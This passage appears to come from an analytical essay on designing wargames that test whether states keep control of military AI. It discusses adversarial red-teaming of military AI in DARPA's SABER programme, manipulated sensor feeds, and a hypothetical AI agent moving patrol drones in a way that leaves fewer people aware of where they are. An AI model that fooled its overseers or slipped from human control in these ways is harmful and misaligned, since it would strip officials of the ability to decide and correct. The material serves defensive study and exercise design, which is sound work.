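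The researchers randomly assigned each team to one of four conditions, in which it received one of two cards, both or neither. The first card gave a team a means of cutting off the neighbour's ability to launch nuclear weapons. Teams with the second card learned that the neighbour could do this to them. The cards used almost the same words, and each described an attack with a high probability of success that would last for an unknown time.

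| What the team was told | Put nuclear forces on alert, first scenario | Used nuclear weapons, second scenario |
|---|---|---|
| It could attack the neighbour's system, and its own was safe | 41% | 21% |
| It could attack, and its own was vulnerable | 38% | 11% |
| It could not attack, and its own was vulnerable | 28% | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | 0% |

No team in this game linked a decision to use nuclear weapons with fear of its own vulnerability, although many scholars had expected a state that feared losing control of its weapons to use them early. Among players who had only the vulnerability, 60% in the first scenario and 48% in the second said it made them more restrained. One mentioned doubts about whether "our nuclear deterrence was real".

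Players were much less cautious about their own attack, despite the matching wording. In the second scenario, 82% of teams with only the attack card used it, as did 92% of those with both cards. Just over 30% of teams without the attack card wrote such an attack into their plans anyway. An umpire should expect a team that thinks it has corrupted an enemy's AI to be similarly confident.

The finding most relevant to national control is that some vulnerable teams, trying to escape doubt, handed authority to launch nuclear weapons to lower commanders or let machines decide. One planned to "protect our NC3 by disabling to bring to an autonomous level", where NC3 stands for nuclear command, control and communications. Such a team would be trying to stop the neighbour from cutting the cabinet off from its weapons, but its ministers would lose the power to decide on a launch or stop one even if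 the neighbour never attacked.

The percentages need careful reading because, with 115 teams spread over four conditions, 21% is only about six teams. The researchers deliberately described a very powerful attack, and they write that such an attack is unlikely to exist unless a state has built a highly centralised system with few backups. The game also had no opponent and no adjudication, which made the teams easy to compare but meant that no team faced the consequences of its plan. A later series, which Schneider describes in *Maritime Crisis Stability War Game, 2021-2023*, used two moves and fixed adjudication while varying the structure of early-warning networks.

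### Where umpires get their odds

A researcher studying how people react to an attack can invent one that works, but a defence ministry testing whether its own system would withstand an attack needs realistic odds of success. If the umpires let every attack succeed, players may learn to reject a good system, or to trust a bad one if every attack fails. The Nautilus Institute's *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* stresses how hard it is to gain covert control of a nuclear command system from a distance. Nobody had to guess such odds for the network attacks in Eligible Receiver, because the red team actually tried to break in.

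The evidence for attacks on military AI is weaker. Researchers have often fooled AI systems, but DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) explains that they have mostly done so in laboratories where they controlled the data and could inspect the model. An enemy would seldom have either advantage. In the field, a dusty lens or a moving target might ruin an attack that worked indoors, but a tired crew might also miss an attack that researchers would catch. DARPA's *SABER* page concludes that the operational security risks of these systems "remain largely unknown".

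SABER, the programme Bastian manages, is meant to reduce this ignorance by building an expert red team and having it attack existing systems in near-battlefield conditions. In the first series of exercises, the red team tries to lower the average speed of a self-driving ground vehicle. In the second, it tries to make a drone's missions fail. Each series lasts nine months and has four experiments, so that DARPA can see whether the attackers improve.

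DARPA scores the red team with a single number, R:

R = 1 / (aP + bT + cC)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. T and C are the time and cost of preparing the attack, put on a common scale, and the weights a, b and c add up to one. If the weights are equal and P, T and C all start at 0.5, R is 2. A better attack that cuts the vehicle's speed to a quarter of normal lowers P to 0.25 and raises R to 2.4, which is the 20% improvement DARPA wants by the third experiment.

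R would not help an umpire much. The red team could gain the same 20% by halving the cost of an attack without slowing the vehicle any further. An umpire needs the components of R separately, above all how often an attack works and how long it takes to prepare. The umpire also needs to know how often the crew notices an attack, which is not among the listed measures.

The programme page, the announcement and Bastian's slides describe SABER's aims, measures and schedule but include no measured success rates, so umpires cannot use them to set odds. Proposals were due in May 2025 and the programme lasts 24 months, so it will end in 2027 at the earliest. Some of its findings will probably stay secret, because the slides provide for classified work.

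Even complete results would cover only part of the table of targets. SABER concentrates on recognition software in vehicles and drones. It does not test the language models behind newer decision-support systems, or the effects of pressure on a supplier or rumours among officers. Until better evidence exists, umpires can run the same crisis several times, changing the odds that the attack works. If the minister's team makes the same choice at 5% as at 40%, the missing figure does not matter much. If the choice changes, the umpires know they need that figure from the engineers.

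### Injects about AI incidents

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), a civilian agency that helps to protect American infrastructure, has run two tabletop exercises on AI incidents with AI companies, federal agencies and foreign partners. According to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, participants worked through an incident with several stages, and the organisers looked at how companies respond and what they share with the government. In the second exercise, AI companies and infrastructure operators tried out a draft playbook for cooperating in such incidents.

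These exercises tested information sharing, not control of a weapon or a military decision. The staged incident is still a good model for a wargame, because players receive evidence at a realistic pace and their suspicion can grow with it. In the ferry crisis, the umpires might first announce that the software has relabelled the ships. An hour later, the supplier's player might learn that another customer has also seen strange labels. Then the minister's staff find a gap in the logs, and a foreign newspaper reports that the neighbour has broken into the system.

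The umpires would decide the true cause before play without telling the players. Each of these injects could indicate either a fault or an attack, so the players have to choose whom to call and whether to keep using the system while they wait. The supplier's move may reveal the most. If its duty manager needs a lawyer's permission to tell the ministry about the other customer, the minister may have to decide about the ferries before she hears about that customer.

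## Strategic surprise and whether a game can produce it

The overnight change to the ferry labels startles the minister but not the umpires, who wrote it into the game. Strategic surprise occurs when the timing, means or author of an event upsets the assumptions behind a state's plans. It is harder to arrange in a game because the people who write the scenario often share those assumptions.

### What an event can upset

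Much of the writing on strategic surprise starts from Pearl Harbor. In *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), the historian Roberta Wohlstetter argued that American intelligence had plenty of signs of a coming Japanese attack, but officers could not pick them out from a mass of irrelevant and misleading reports, which she called noise. In *Surprise Attack* (1982), the political scientist Richard Betts studied a longer series of sudden attacks and concluded that warnings had usually reached national leaders, who hesitated to believe them or to act. On either account, an event can surprise a government even if a junior analyst predicted it.

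A state is surprised about timing when it expects an attack, but not so soon. The neighbour might land its soldiers during the hour when the minister's supplier has taken the software down, or during the months when her staff are switching suppliers.

Surprise about means occurs when a known enemy uses an unexpected method. For example, planners may prepare for the neighbour to jam their drones, but it may instead give up radios and telephones, leaving few signals for a system built to sort intercepted communications.

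A surprise may also come from a party that nobody had listed as an opponent. A supplier might suspend its service during a mobilisation, or an ally's government might order it to, much as the American directive of June 2026 cut off customers in friendly countries.

Finally, an event can upset assumptions about the rules. Suppose the minister's model runs in a commercial data centre in a neutral country. Everyone knows the neighbour could sabotage the building, but the planners assume it would not dare.

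A single event can upset several of these assumptions at once. Who caused the event probably matters most for national control, because a state can shoot back at a neighbour but has to negotiate with an ally or a supplier, and different officials handle fighting and negotiating.

### The sceptic's argument

A sceptic can doubt that any game prepares a state for strategic surprises. Designers can script only events they imagine, and a strategic surprise is one they did not imagine, so a game cannot test how a state would cope with it.

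In a 1987 essay on war games, extracted in Conversable Economist's *Thomas Schelling* (2020), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that games can generate insights that analysis, reflection and discussion cannot. His reason was that nobody, however rigorous or imaginative, is able "to draw up a list of the things that would never occur to him". An opponent with a different mind can supply an idea that would never have occurred to an analyst working alone. Schelling granted that games have other merits, such as making people think faster and letting them try out policies that they would not yet propose in earnest, but he wrote that those merits alone give no reason why ordinary analysis could not produce the same insights.

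So the sceptic's first premise holds for a scripted exercise but not for a game with a free opponent, because a player on the other team can think of a surprise the designers did not imagine and act on it.

The second premise is mistaken because a game only has to surprise the players, such as the minister. The designers and umpires may know everything in advance. Wohlstetter and Betts both described governments that failed to act on information their own people held, and umpires can reproduce that situation by hiding a good warning among bad ones.

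A game can test recovery without predicting the cause of the shock, so the conclusion would not follow even if both premises were true. A bankrupt supplier, an export order, a severed cable or a convincing rumour of sabotage could each leave the minister's staff without their software. The umpires can remove it without explanation and time how long the staff take to identify the ferries by other means. This works less well if the software keeps running but gives slightly bad advice, because practice at working without it helps only once somebody has decided to stop trusting it.

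What survives of the sceptic's case is the idea that occurs to nobody in the room, on either team.

### What repeated games can miss

Admiral Nimitz said that the Naval War College's games had missed only the kamikaze attacks. In the version of his remark that Navy Matters' *War Games* (2013) reproduces, he attributed the games' foresight to their repetition "by so many people and in so many different ways", but said of the kamikaze, "we had not visualized these".

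Repeating a game with different teams makes a surprising move more likely to appear. Suppose each team has a 10% chance of thinking of a certain move. One game will probably miss it, but across 20 games, the chance that at least one team finds it is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. If each team's chance is only 0.1%, 20 games raise it to just 2%. These figures hold only if the teams think independently, which officers from the same college may not. Crashing aircraft into ships on purpose was presumably almost unthinkable to men who assumed that a pilot wants to come home.

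The omission had serious consequences. According to a U.S. Naval Institute account (1946), American naval forces in the Pacific suffered almost twice as many casualties in the last seven months of the war as in any comparable earlier period. The account attributes the overwhelming majority of these losses to the kamikaze campaign, which it describes as a calculated operation rather than an act of desperation. A Japanese planner had therefore been able to think of the campaign, but nobody in Newport had played that planner well enough to think of it too.

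Nimitz's claim also can't be true as he put it, since he took over the Pacific Fleet within weeks of Pearl Harbor. The college may well have gamed a surprise attack by Japan, but the fleet was still surprised. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Nimitz Way* recounts that his 1923 thesis at the college included the advice to "attempt to surprise and deceive the enemy". A game can give officers an idea without leading anyone to act on it years later.

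### Players surprised by their own plans

Players can also be surprised by where their own decisions lead. Proud Prophet, a 1983 game, ended in a simulated nuclear exchange that the players' own moves had helped to bring about. Rautenbach quotes the game's closing message, "May you burn in hell like you are going to burn here", and writes that the game shocked its participants.

It is hard to know how far to trust this example. War Room, the US Army War College's online journal, notes that information about the game remains scarce and that the Defense Department heavily redacted the after-action report before releasing it. Outsiders therefore cannot fully determine how much of the ending came from the players and how much from the umpires' rulings. This was also a single game, and the claim that it changed policy comes from later accounts.

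Still, ministers could make the same kind of mistake about military AI. A cabinet might let an AI agent move its patrol drones, believing that ministers can take back control whenever they like, and then discover over several turns of the game that the longer the agent moves the drones, the fewer people know where they are.

Rautenbach wants researchers to study AI in nuclear crises with experimental wargames, and argues that the games' simplified rules still leave room for invention, as chess does. That is true of moves within the rules, but several of the surprises that threaten national control come from outside them, such as the owner of an AI system withdrawing it. Experimenters also need every group to face comparable events, so they tend to limit the opponent or leave it out, as Schneider and colleagues did in their game about nuclear command systems. Experimental games are better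 for measuring how people react to a known shock than for discovering a new one.

### A free opponent, then a script

Millennium Challenge 2002 shows what can happen when an opponent finds something new. It combined live exercise and simulation, with over 13,500 personnel at 25 locations, according to the U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report*. It cost $250 million. The command wanted to assess "rapid decisive operations", a concept for winning quickly through better information. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine Corps general, played an enemy general who held the south of a fictional country on the Gulf.

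Van Riper struck first, attacking a fleet of 16 American ships with forces that included fast patrol boats and converted civilian craft, according to OODA Loop's *Preparing to Fail*. His attack beat the simulated battle group within ten minutes, according to the National Security Archive's *Rigged War Game Exposed US Vulnerability to Low-Tech Warfare* (2024).

The American side, called Blue, had received warnings. In *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002*, Van Riper (2002) quotes an intelligence summary of 15 July, according to which his forces were training to hit a valuable American vessel almost simultaneously with missiles from ships and aircraft. On 26 July he rehearsed the attack over land with about two-thirds of the aircraft he meant to use, and saw no reaction. Blue had also sent him an ultimatum that expired on 27 July, and he expected the war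 to start when it expired. Most of this fits Wohlstetter's account of strategic surprise.

A sunken fleet would have left thousands of people with little to do. A retired naval officer with 30 years' experience assessed the losses and found that they included major warships and four amphibious ships. The exercise's control group instead ruled that only four ships had sunk, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship. According to Van Riper, the group had worked backwards from the "minimal ships needed to enable Blue JTF [joint task force] to continue the exercise".

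Two days after the ultimatum expired, the exercise director began sending orders directly to Van Riper's chief of staff, bypassing Van Riper. Some specified which air-defence missiles Red, the enemy force, should expose to attack and which it should switch off. On 5 August, Blue found it could not gather enough force to take four islands, so the control group had Red's troops on two of them surrender. Blue also could not find Van Riper's character, even after his staff had entered the character's position in the simulation. The organisers scripted the character's whereabouts each day until his planned death on 9 August.

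Van Riper recorded mostly mundane reasons for these restrictions. Red could not start a significant attack between nine at night and nine in the morning, because there were too few staff to run the simulation around the clock. It could not shoot down a transport aircraft, because the computer handling Blue's deployment was short of memory. Red's defences had to weaken on schedule because real units were waiting to carry out their landings. When Red asked to use chemical weapons, the director first replied that this did not fit the general's character, and the organisers later explained that Blue's response would have been too secret for the exercise. The fixed timetable and the use of real troops were enough to rig the game, whether or not anyone intended it.

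Joint Forces Command disagreed about what this meant for the results. A spokesman said the exercise had properly validated the main concepts. Vice Admiral Marty Mayer acknowledged that the organisers had constrained Van Riper in places, but said they had done so to let the experiment run. According to Task & Purpose's *The lost lesson of Millennium Challenge 2002*, the command conceded in its own review that the organisers had limited free play so that Blue would win.

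The two sides therefore agree that the organisers constrained Red, but disagree about whether the results still count. Van Riper was hardly neutral, but he assessed each restriction separately and judged several minor. He concluded that the command could present the event only as a training exercise. He is surely right about the scripted parts, since an outcome the organisers arranged is no evidence for the concept they were assessing. Refloating the fleet was defensible, provided the first result stayed on the record.

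Millennium Challenge did not test AI, but its practical lesson for a ministry that wants to test control over AI is to decide in advance what will happen if its players lose the system on the first morning. The ministry could let that game run to its end, record the result, and then openly start a second one.

### A loss that many people had predicted

In October 2020 the Pentagon used a classified wargame to test a new concept for fighting a major war. General John Hyten, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the country's second-highest officer, told an industry audience in July 2021 that the concept had "failed miserably". He said a red team that had studied American forces for 20 years "just ran rings around us" and knew what the American side would do before it acted (Defense News' *Hyten explains new acquisition directives to industry* (2021) covers this part of the speech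 at greater length).

American forces had planned on having information everywhere, as they had since the first Gulf War. Hyten asked, "what happens if right from the beginning that information is not available?", and said this was the big problem they had faced. Defense One's *'It Failed Miserably'* (2021) goes further, reporting that the American team lost access to its networks almost immediately. It also cites a defence official who said one scenario was a battle for Taiwan. Neither report explains whether the red team cut the networks through its own play, in which case the game exposed a vulnerability, or the umpires imposed the loss, in which case it tested only how the Americans coped.

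Hyten is unlikely to provide more detail. In the Brookings Institution's *A Conversation with Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff* (2021), he said that nobody in his position would ever define a vulnerability in public. But he also said that the military had been talking about its vulnerable satellites for a decade, and that the same problems were still in the budget. The military thus knew the danger of losing information but had not given it enough weight in the new concept, which is closer to what Betts described than to a failure of imagination.

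CNAS's *Confronting Chaos* (2021), from a Washington think tank, calls the defeat "a very big deal" because the department had spent years on a concept meant to guide all the services. Some defence thinkers had dismissed the defeat, since American teams often lose wargames. The Joint Chiefs did change the concept, issuing new requirements for command and control, logistics, long-range fires and information. In the Defense Writers Group's *General John E. Hyten* (2021), a transcript from that October, Hyten said more mildly that the concept "didn't work quite right". He added that the revised version was doing pretty well in further games, though outsiders have only his word for that.

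One of his remedies was for units to keep operating when disconnected. Their orders would state the mission and leave the method to them, and they would reconnect briefly to exchange information. Van Riper's Red had fought in much this way in 2002, using couriers for its most sensitive messages and flashing lights from control towers to signal its aircraft to take off. Forces that rely on AI would need a similar fallback, but as far as public accounts show, the game did not test one for AI.

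### Leaving room for surprise

These cases suggest that organisers more often suppress surprise than fail to imagine it. The red team should therefore be allowed to play freely, but it also needs to know its target. The red team of 2020 drew on 20 years of study. A team testing control over AI should understand the supplier's contract, the ally's export rules and the ministry's staffing, and be allowed to exploit them all. It should also be free to act at night. Van Riper's night-time restrictions covered half of every day, and a similar ban would have hidden the trouble on the island, where the only engineer was asleep.

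Starting an exercise without notice tests whether people are available and whether the fallback works when nobody has prepared it. Eligible Receiver 97 tested American commands this way. Ministers are harder to surprise because their offices control their diaries, but the organisers can announce the week without giving the hour. A few safety officers have to know the plan so that nobody mistakes the exercise for a real attack or interrupts a real operation.

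Organisers should also hide injects from the most senior players, even if one of them is paying for the game. A minister who has approved the list of events will only be pretending to be surprised when the supplier fails. Millennium Challenge suggests a way to extend this secrecy to allies. Van Riper hid his plans from the ambassador who played his own government, and learned only from the ambassador's notes after the exercise that the ambassador had been hiding his own aims too. In the ferry crisis, the person playing the minister's closest ally could have private instructions to halt the software if the fighting spreads, so that the minister also faces a surprise from her own side.

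A separate team should challenge the scenario's assumptions before play begins. The red team cannot easily do this while also playing the neighbour, and the umpires may share the players' blind spots. In 2002, Blue expected Van Riper's forces to switch to mobile and satellite phones once it had destroyed their main networks. The control group's intelligence staff believed the same until detailed briefings from Van Riper's side changed their minds. An assumptions team would list the plan's assumptions, such as that the ally will give warning or that the old analysis tools still run, and ask how each could be false. Schelling's limit applies to this team as well, so its members should not all come from the ministry. A former employee of the supplier or an official who has administered another country's export controls would be a good choice.

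## Designing a wargame that can show control failing

To learn whether a state would keep control of its military AI, organisers have to build a game in which the state could lose control. *Wargame Pathologies* (Weuve, Perla and colleagues, 2004) lists the ways each part of a professional wargame can go wrong, from the scenario to the eventual audience. One such failure is a game whose outcome the designers have settled in advance, sometimes without meaning to. Like most of the failures listed, it is easier to prevent in the design than to repair during play.

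In an invented example, a mid-sized state rents a foreign model to plan its air defences. The model proposes where to place missile batteries and when to have fighters in the air. Once an officer approves a plan, separate software on the state's own network turns it into movement orders. The game has six turns, each covering six hours, and opens with a neighbour massing aircraft near the border. In turn two, the supplier's government withdraws access to the model. In turn three, the neighbour manipulates one of the four data feeds that show aircraft tracks, so that a busy stretch of border looks quiet. Half the teams have rehearsed a fallback, in which staff officers plan with a map, a printed list of priorities and an older, domestically made program.

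### A claim that play could refute

It is better to design a wargame around a claim that its result could contradict. A request to "explore resilience in AI-enabled air defence" contains no such claim. A ministry could instead test the claim that teams that have rehearsed the fallback are more likely than other teams to have an approved plan covering every listed site within 12 hours of losing the model. If the rehearsed teams do no better, the ministry has learned that its rehearsals are not working.

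A claim that something always happens is easier to refute than a claim about how often it happens. If the ministry believes that the chief of defence can always halt the movement software within an hour, one play in which he fails is enough to refute it, provided the umpires ruled fairly. Testing a claim about how often he succeeds would take many plays.

Without a definite claim, a game easily turns into a conversation. Weuve and colleagues reprint an essay in which Robert Rubel of the US Naval War College complains that organisations hold discussions, call them wargames and then write that "the game demonstrated" something. His test is whether the report describes what happened or only what people said. The air-defence game should produce plans, orders and a clock time for each.

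The claim also has to be one that a game can test. Players can show whether a staff copes without the model, but engineers would have to run tests on a firing range to find out whether the model's plans would shoot down more aircraft.

### Players with the right authority

The designers should work out who would actually make each decision, then give each of those people a role. This case needs at least a defence minister, a chief of defence, an air-defence commander, a legal adviser and the official who manages the supplier's contract. Only the contract official can call the supplier's emergency line, and the game cannot reveal this if that role is missing. The designers could easily leave it out because the official has no part in fighting a war.

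Players need not hold the job they play in real life. Weuve and colleagues think a former ambassador could play the American president in a game about reorganising NATO, but a junior naval lieutenant probably could not. People playing far above their experience tend to go back to making decisions at the level they know. A captain playing the minister may start moving batteries himself, and observers could mistake this casting problem for a failure of ministerial control. Designers can help by giving the player a realistic set of options and a short brief on what ministers decide.

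Researchers have not settled how much players' seniority matters. According to Tecott's *Article Review 157* (2022), Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider (2022) propose in *Wargaming for International Relations research* that elite players resemble real decision-makers more closely than the people who usually answer surveys. Reddie (2024) still lists the choice between elite and non-elite players among the open questions about experimental games. A mid-sized state could not fill dozens of teams with former ministers, but it could put its few senior people into some of the plays and mid-career officers into the rest, then check whether the two groups behave differently.

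The organisers should toss a coin to decide which teams rehearse the fallback. If teams volunteer, the keenest officers will probably rehearse, and their keenness may explain the result. The other teams should spend the same afternoon together at a general briefing about the model, so that the rehearsed teams don't also get more practice at working together. Nobody should play twice, because a returning player would expect the model to disappear.

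### What each side knows

For every turn, the designers write a sheet for each role that lists what that person would know. The air-defence commander sees all four feeds, but the minister gets a summary. The neighbour's players know which feed they have manipulated, but not whether anyone believes it. Prewritten plans replace the model's output, so every team receives the same advice in turn one.

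Players may also lack information because the umpires are busy. Rubel describes umpires telling a commander what share of his force he has lost but not why, because they have no time to explain or do not know themselves. The way the game is run causes this uncertainty, though it can look like the fog of war. In one large game he recalls, the shared display sometimes used a single symbol for several enemy units, and overworked umpires did not remove units that the American side had destroyed. The commanders noticed and stopped trusting the display altogether.

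That accident would ruin a game about manipulated data, because players would report the organisers' mistakes as enemy action. Technicians should therefore check the game's own equipment every turn and announce any real fault at once. Players will then know that any other oddity is part of the simulated crisis, but they will still have to work out whether it comes from a malfunction, a ruse or manipulation.

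Players can also learn too much from the way the game runs. Weuve and colleagues describe a naval officer who played a computer game that normally advanced two minutes at a time but switched to 30-second turns when missiles were on their way. He kept his radars off until the turns shortened, then switched them on and fired. In the air-defence game, a team might notice that umpires gather round the table in turn three. The organisers can prevent this by making all six turns the same length, staffing them alike and including a harmless oddity in each.

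### A red team with its own aims

The neighbour's team should have a goal other than defeating the state's software. For example, it might want to fly supplies to a separatist region across the border without losing more than two transport aircraft or bringing the state's ally into the war. It might send the transports through the area where the state's screen shows no activity, or hold them back and let the state grow suspicious of its own feeds. A team told only to attack the AI would have no reason to wait.

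The limits on Red matter as much as its goal. Weuve and colleagues warn that players often pursue the written victory conditions and overlook those the designers thought too obvious to write down. A side may, for example, defeat one country but start a war with another in the process. If the neighbour would face consequences for being caught, Red's brief should state them. Weuve and colleagues also warn against a Red that thinks like Blue and against one that rigidly follows its supposed doctrine. Red's players therefore need their own preparation, ideally from someone who has studied the real neighbour.

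To keep the plays comparable, the loss of access and the manipulated feed always occur at set times, and Red chooses among four prepared operations to exploit them. The ministry should first run a few open games in which Red picks its own targets and timing. Whatever works there can be added to the fixed version.

### Rules before play

Umpires' rulings can decide the result of the whole test. In *Adjudication*, Downes-Martin (2013) treats all umpires as dominant players and argues that assuming they are impartial makes results unreliable on new problems, with little experience or data to draw on. Control over military AI is one of those problems. Tecott notes that umpires often work in a hurry and out of sight, with teaching or research goals of their own. They sometimes steer a game where they want without admitting that they have a "thumb on the scale".

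In the best-known example, the Japanese navy rehearsed the Midway operation in games aboard the battleship *Yamato* in early May 1942. The familiar account is in a post-war book by two Japanese naval officers, Mitsuo Fuchida and Masatake Okumiya. Okumiya, who was umpiring, rolled dice for an attack by American land-based bombers and ruled that they had scored nine hits and sunk two aircraft carriers, *Akagi* and *Kaga*. Rear Admiral Matome Ugaki, who was directing the games, cut the hits to three, which left *Kaga* sunk and *Akagi* only damaged. *Kaga* later returned to the games for the next operation. A month later, American dive bombers sank both ships at Midway, along with two other carriers.

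Ugaki's first ruling was reasonable, although people usually tell this as a story of an admiral cheating. In the real battle, the high-flying American bombers from Midway hit no carriers, so three hits was closer to the truth than nine. According to the same book, Ugaki also asked what the carrier force would do if American carriers appeared on its flank while its aircraft were away bombing the island, and he received a vague answer. Carrying on without making the staff work out a proper answer was the worse mistake. Historians have disputed other parts of Fuchida's account of the battle, so the details of the games are less certain than their fame suggests.

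Like the refloating of the sunken fleet in Millennium Challenge 2002, Ugaki's correction would have done little harm if the first result had stayed on the record. A ministry can also agree in advance who may overrule an umpire. Ugaki was a poor choice because he was chief of staff to the admiral whose plan the games were testing.

In the air-defence game, rulings about the supplier and the software could decide the result. Umpires may have to rule on whether anyone answers the emergency line at night, or whether the state can cancel a movement order after the model has gone without relying on the supplier's service. The designers should get these answers from the contract and the engineers, write them down and apply them in every play. For combat, the Naval War College has military and scientific experts agree beforehand on probabilities for common engagements. Compton and colleagues write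 that these become look-up tables for the umpires.

Tables can be wrong too. Rubel's students once complained that their aircraft were doing badly in a computer-assisted game. The staff eventually found that the program gave tactical aircraft only 25% effectiveness at night, a figure entered before night-vision equipment came into use. They had kept updating other parts of the program but hadn't noticed this figure. Each number in the umpires' book should therefore have a source, a date and the name of someone who can defend it.

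In rigid adjudication, the umpire follows fixed rules. In free adjudication, the umpire relies on judgment, and in semi-rigid adjudication, the umpire may alter the rules' result. In the preprint *Thumb on the scale*, Epstein (2026) measured the consistency of these methods by having judges rule twice on 378 player actions with the same dice rolls. Judges changed 3–6% of outcomes the second time under semi-rigid rules, against 14–16% under free adjudication. The judges were AI systems, so the percentages may not apply to human umpires, but it makes sense that a judge who starts from a rule will waver less. Epstein stresses that a consistent ruling can still be wrong.

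The same experiment shows that a fair-looking total can hide many disagreements over individual outcomes. A panel of four AI judges reversed 40 of the 378 outcomes that fixed rules had produced, but the number of successes rose by only eight because the changes went in both directions. Ministries that check only whether umpires are too generous overall would miss these reversals.

Semi-rigid rules suit the air-defence case. The rulebook settles anything that affects the measures. Umpires use judgment on everything else, such as whether a neutral government protests, and explain each ruling in a sentence. Umpires should not know which teams have rehearsed, and each should handle both rehearsed and unrehearsed teams, so that a harsh umpire does not make one group look worse.

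### Four measures and a record of reasons

| Measure | How the umpires record it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Hours to restore the function | From the loss of the model until the right person approves a plan covering every listed site | Some teams never restore it, and leaving them out makes the average look better |
| Turns until players notice the manipulation | From turn three until a player names the manipulated feed and the team stops relying on it | A team that distrusts everything may seem alert |
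| Share of consequential actions with proper approval | Actions approved beforehand by the right person, divided by all actions on a list written before play | A team that takes one action and approves it scores 100% |
| Whether players can stop the system | From the order to halt the movement software until the last battery confirms | An umpire may assume that the order arrives |

The first measure is the easiest to get wrong. If the umpires' book sets the time for planning by hand at nine hours, every team that tries it will take nine hours, and the result will only repeat the ministry's guess. The players should do the planning themselves. The designers can give them a smaller task, with eight sites to protect instead of eighty, and time working officers on both versions to see how many minutes of the small task correspond to an hour of the real one.

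The manipulated feed stays in use after teams lose the model, because the fallback takes its aircraft tracks from the same four sources. Rehearsal could help or hinder detection, since officers who plot tracks by hand may spot a gap sooner or be too busy plotting to notice it. Every team loses the model before the feed goes wrong, so testing how a rested team with a working model would respond to the same manipulation would need another set of plays.

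For the third measure, the list of consequential actions might include firing on an aircraft, moving a battery away from the capital and letting junior officers decide when to fire, with a note of who has the authority to approve each one. If a team takes ten such actions and the right authority approved seven of them in advance, it scores 70%. The report should also give the number of actions, so that readers can recognise a team that scored well by doing very little.

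Turn five tests whether the players can stop the software. The umpires tell them that the movement software is still carrying out the last approved plan and is about to move a battery away from the capital. The players can recognize this as a bad idea without the foreign model, but someone must know how to halt the software and have the authority to do it.

These figures will not show why a team failed. According to Downes-Martin, another cause of unreliable results is the habit of treating players' decisions as a game's main output. Weuve and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of a game's data is in the players' heads and is lost unless someone collects it immediately. For each consequential action, a player could fill in a short form giving the time, the information used and the alternative the team rejected. The form must not include a question about whether players trust the feeds,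 because that would alert them. Analysts should interview players one at a time after the last turn, before a group discussion makes their recollections more alike.

Organisers with expensive guests also often skip ahead to the next phase when time runs short. Rubel points out that somebody then has to assume what the players would have decided in between. In this game, the skipped hours might be the ones in which a team would have been rebuilding its plan. It is better to stop early, record how far the team had got and cover the remaining turns in a later game.

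### How many plays

Suppose the ministry plays the game twice, once with a rehearsed team and once with an unrehearsed one. Suppose also that 70% of rehearsed teams would restore the function within 12 hours, against 40% of unrehearsed teams. The chance that only the rehearsed team succeeds is 0.7 × 0.6, or 42%. The two teams get the same result 46% of the time, and only the unrehearsed team succeeds 12% of the time. The ministry would therefore have a 58% chance of seeing no benefit from rehearsal or seeing the unrehearsed team do better.

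Ten plays of each kind are still too few. The typical result would be seven successes against four, but if rehearsal made no difference and 55% of all teams succeeded, luck would produce a gap at least that wide about a quarter of the time.

Researchers usually set two standards before choosing a number. A 5% significance level means that if rehearsal made no difference, the experiment would wrongly find one about one time in 20. A power of 80% means that if the true rates were 40% and 70%, the experiment would detect the difference four times out of five. The standard formula for comparing two success rates, p₁ and p₂, with average p̄, gives the number of plays needed in each condition:

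n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With p₁ = 0.4, p₂ = 0.7 and p̄ = 0.55, the numerator is about (1.38 + 0.56)², or 3.77. Dividing by 0.3² (0.09) gives about 42 plays per condition, or 84 in all.

The number depends heavily on how much rehearsal helps:

| Success rate without rehearsal | Success rate with rehearsal | Plays needed per condition |
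|---|---|---|
| 40% | 80% | 23 |
| 40% | 70% | 42 |
| 40% | 60% | 97 |
| 40% | 50% | 388 |

Erratic umpires increase the number of plays needed, and so the cost. If their mistakes reversed the recorded result of one play in ten at random, the observed rates would move from 40% and 70% to 42% and 66%. The ministry would then need 67 plays per condition to detect the same real effect.

The ministry should also choose its main measure before play, in this case whether a team restores the function within 12 hours. If it tested all four measures at the 5% level and they varied independently, the chance of at least one false finding would be 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. The other three are still worth reporting as leads for a later experiment.

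With five players to a team, 84 plays need 420 people, not counting umpires and Red. If each turn covers six hours of the scenario and takes half an hour to play, one play lasts three hours, and two rooms each hosting two plays a day would finish in 21 working days. Schneider and colleagues recruited more players than that for their game about nuclear command systems, so the numbers are feasible, though a small defence ministry would find them hard to manage. Some researchers run such games online to reach enough people, but players then don't experience the noise and crowding of a shared room.

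### One rich game or many simple ones

A three-hour game leaves out a great deal. Tecott reports that Lin-Greenberg and colleagues describe the choice as a trade-off, because the features that immerse players can also make it harder to isolate the effect of any one factor. A rich version of the air-defence game might last three days and include a parliament, a press office, an ally and a Red team free to try anything. If the fallback failed in that game, the cause could be poor rehearsal, hostile press coverage or a quarrel between the chief of defence and the minister.

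Defenders of the single expert game think that demanding statistics from it misunderstands the method. Compton and colleagues compare such demands to criticising a historian for not using regression analysis. They think the game's value lies in the players' discussions of what to do when something unexpected happens. They also fear false precision, because people who would argue with an umpire may accept a model's output without question. Weuve and colleagues likewise regard the analysis of a wargame as closer to history than to science, and expect it to raise issues rather than supply lessons.

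Rautenbach, however, points out that simpler rules allow dozens or even hundreds more plays, so researchers can trace an effect to its cause. According to an article in War on the Rocks, the most effective wargames are easy to learn, limited in scope and short enough to fit senior leaders' schedules.

Advocates of expert games are right that rich games help discover failures. Nobody would think to count how often the contract official is asleep until a rich game had shown that this matters. But the ministry's claim is about frequency, and one game, however good the discussion, cannot show that rehearsal raises the success rate from 40% to 70%. It therefore makes sense to play two or three rich games first, choose the failure that looks most serious, and build the short game to measure how often it occurs.

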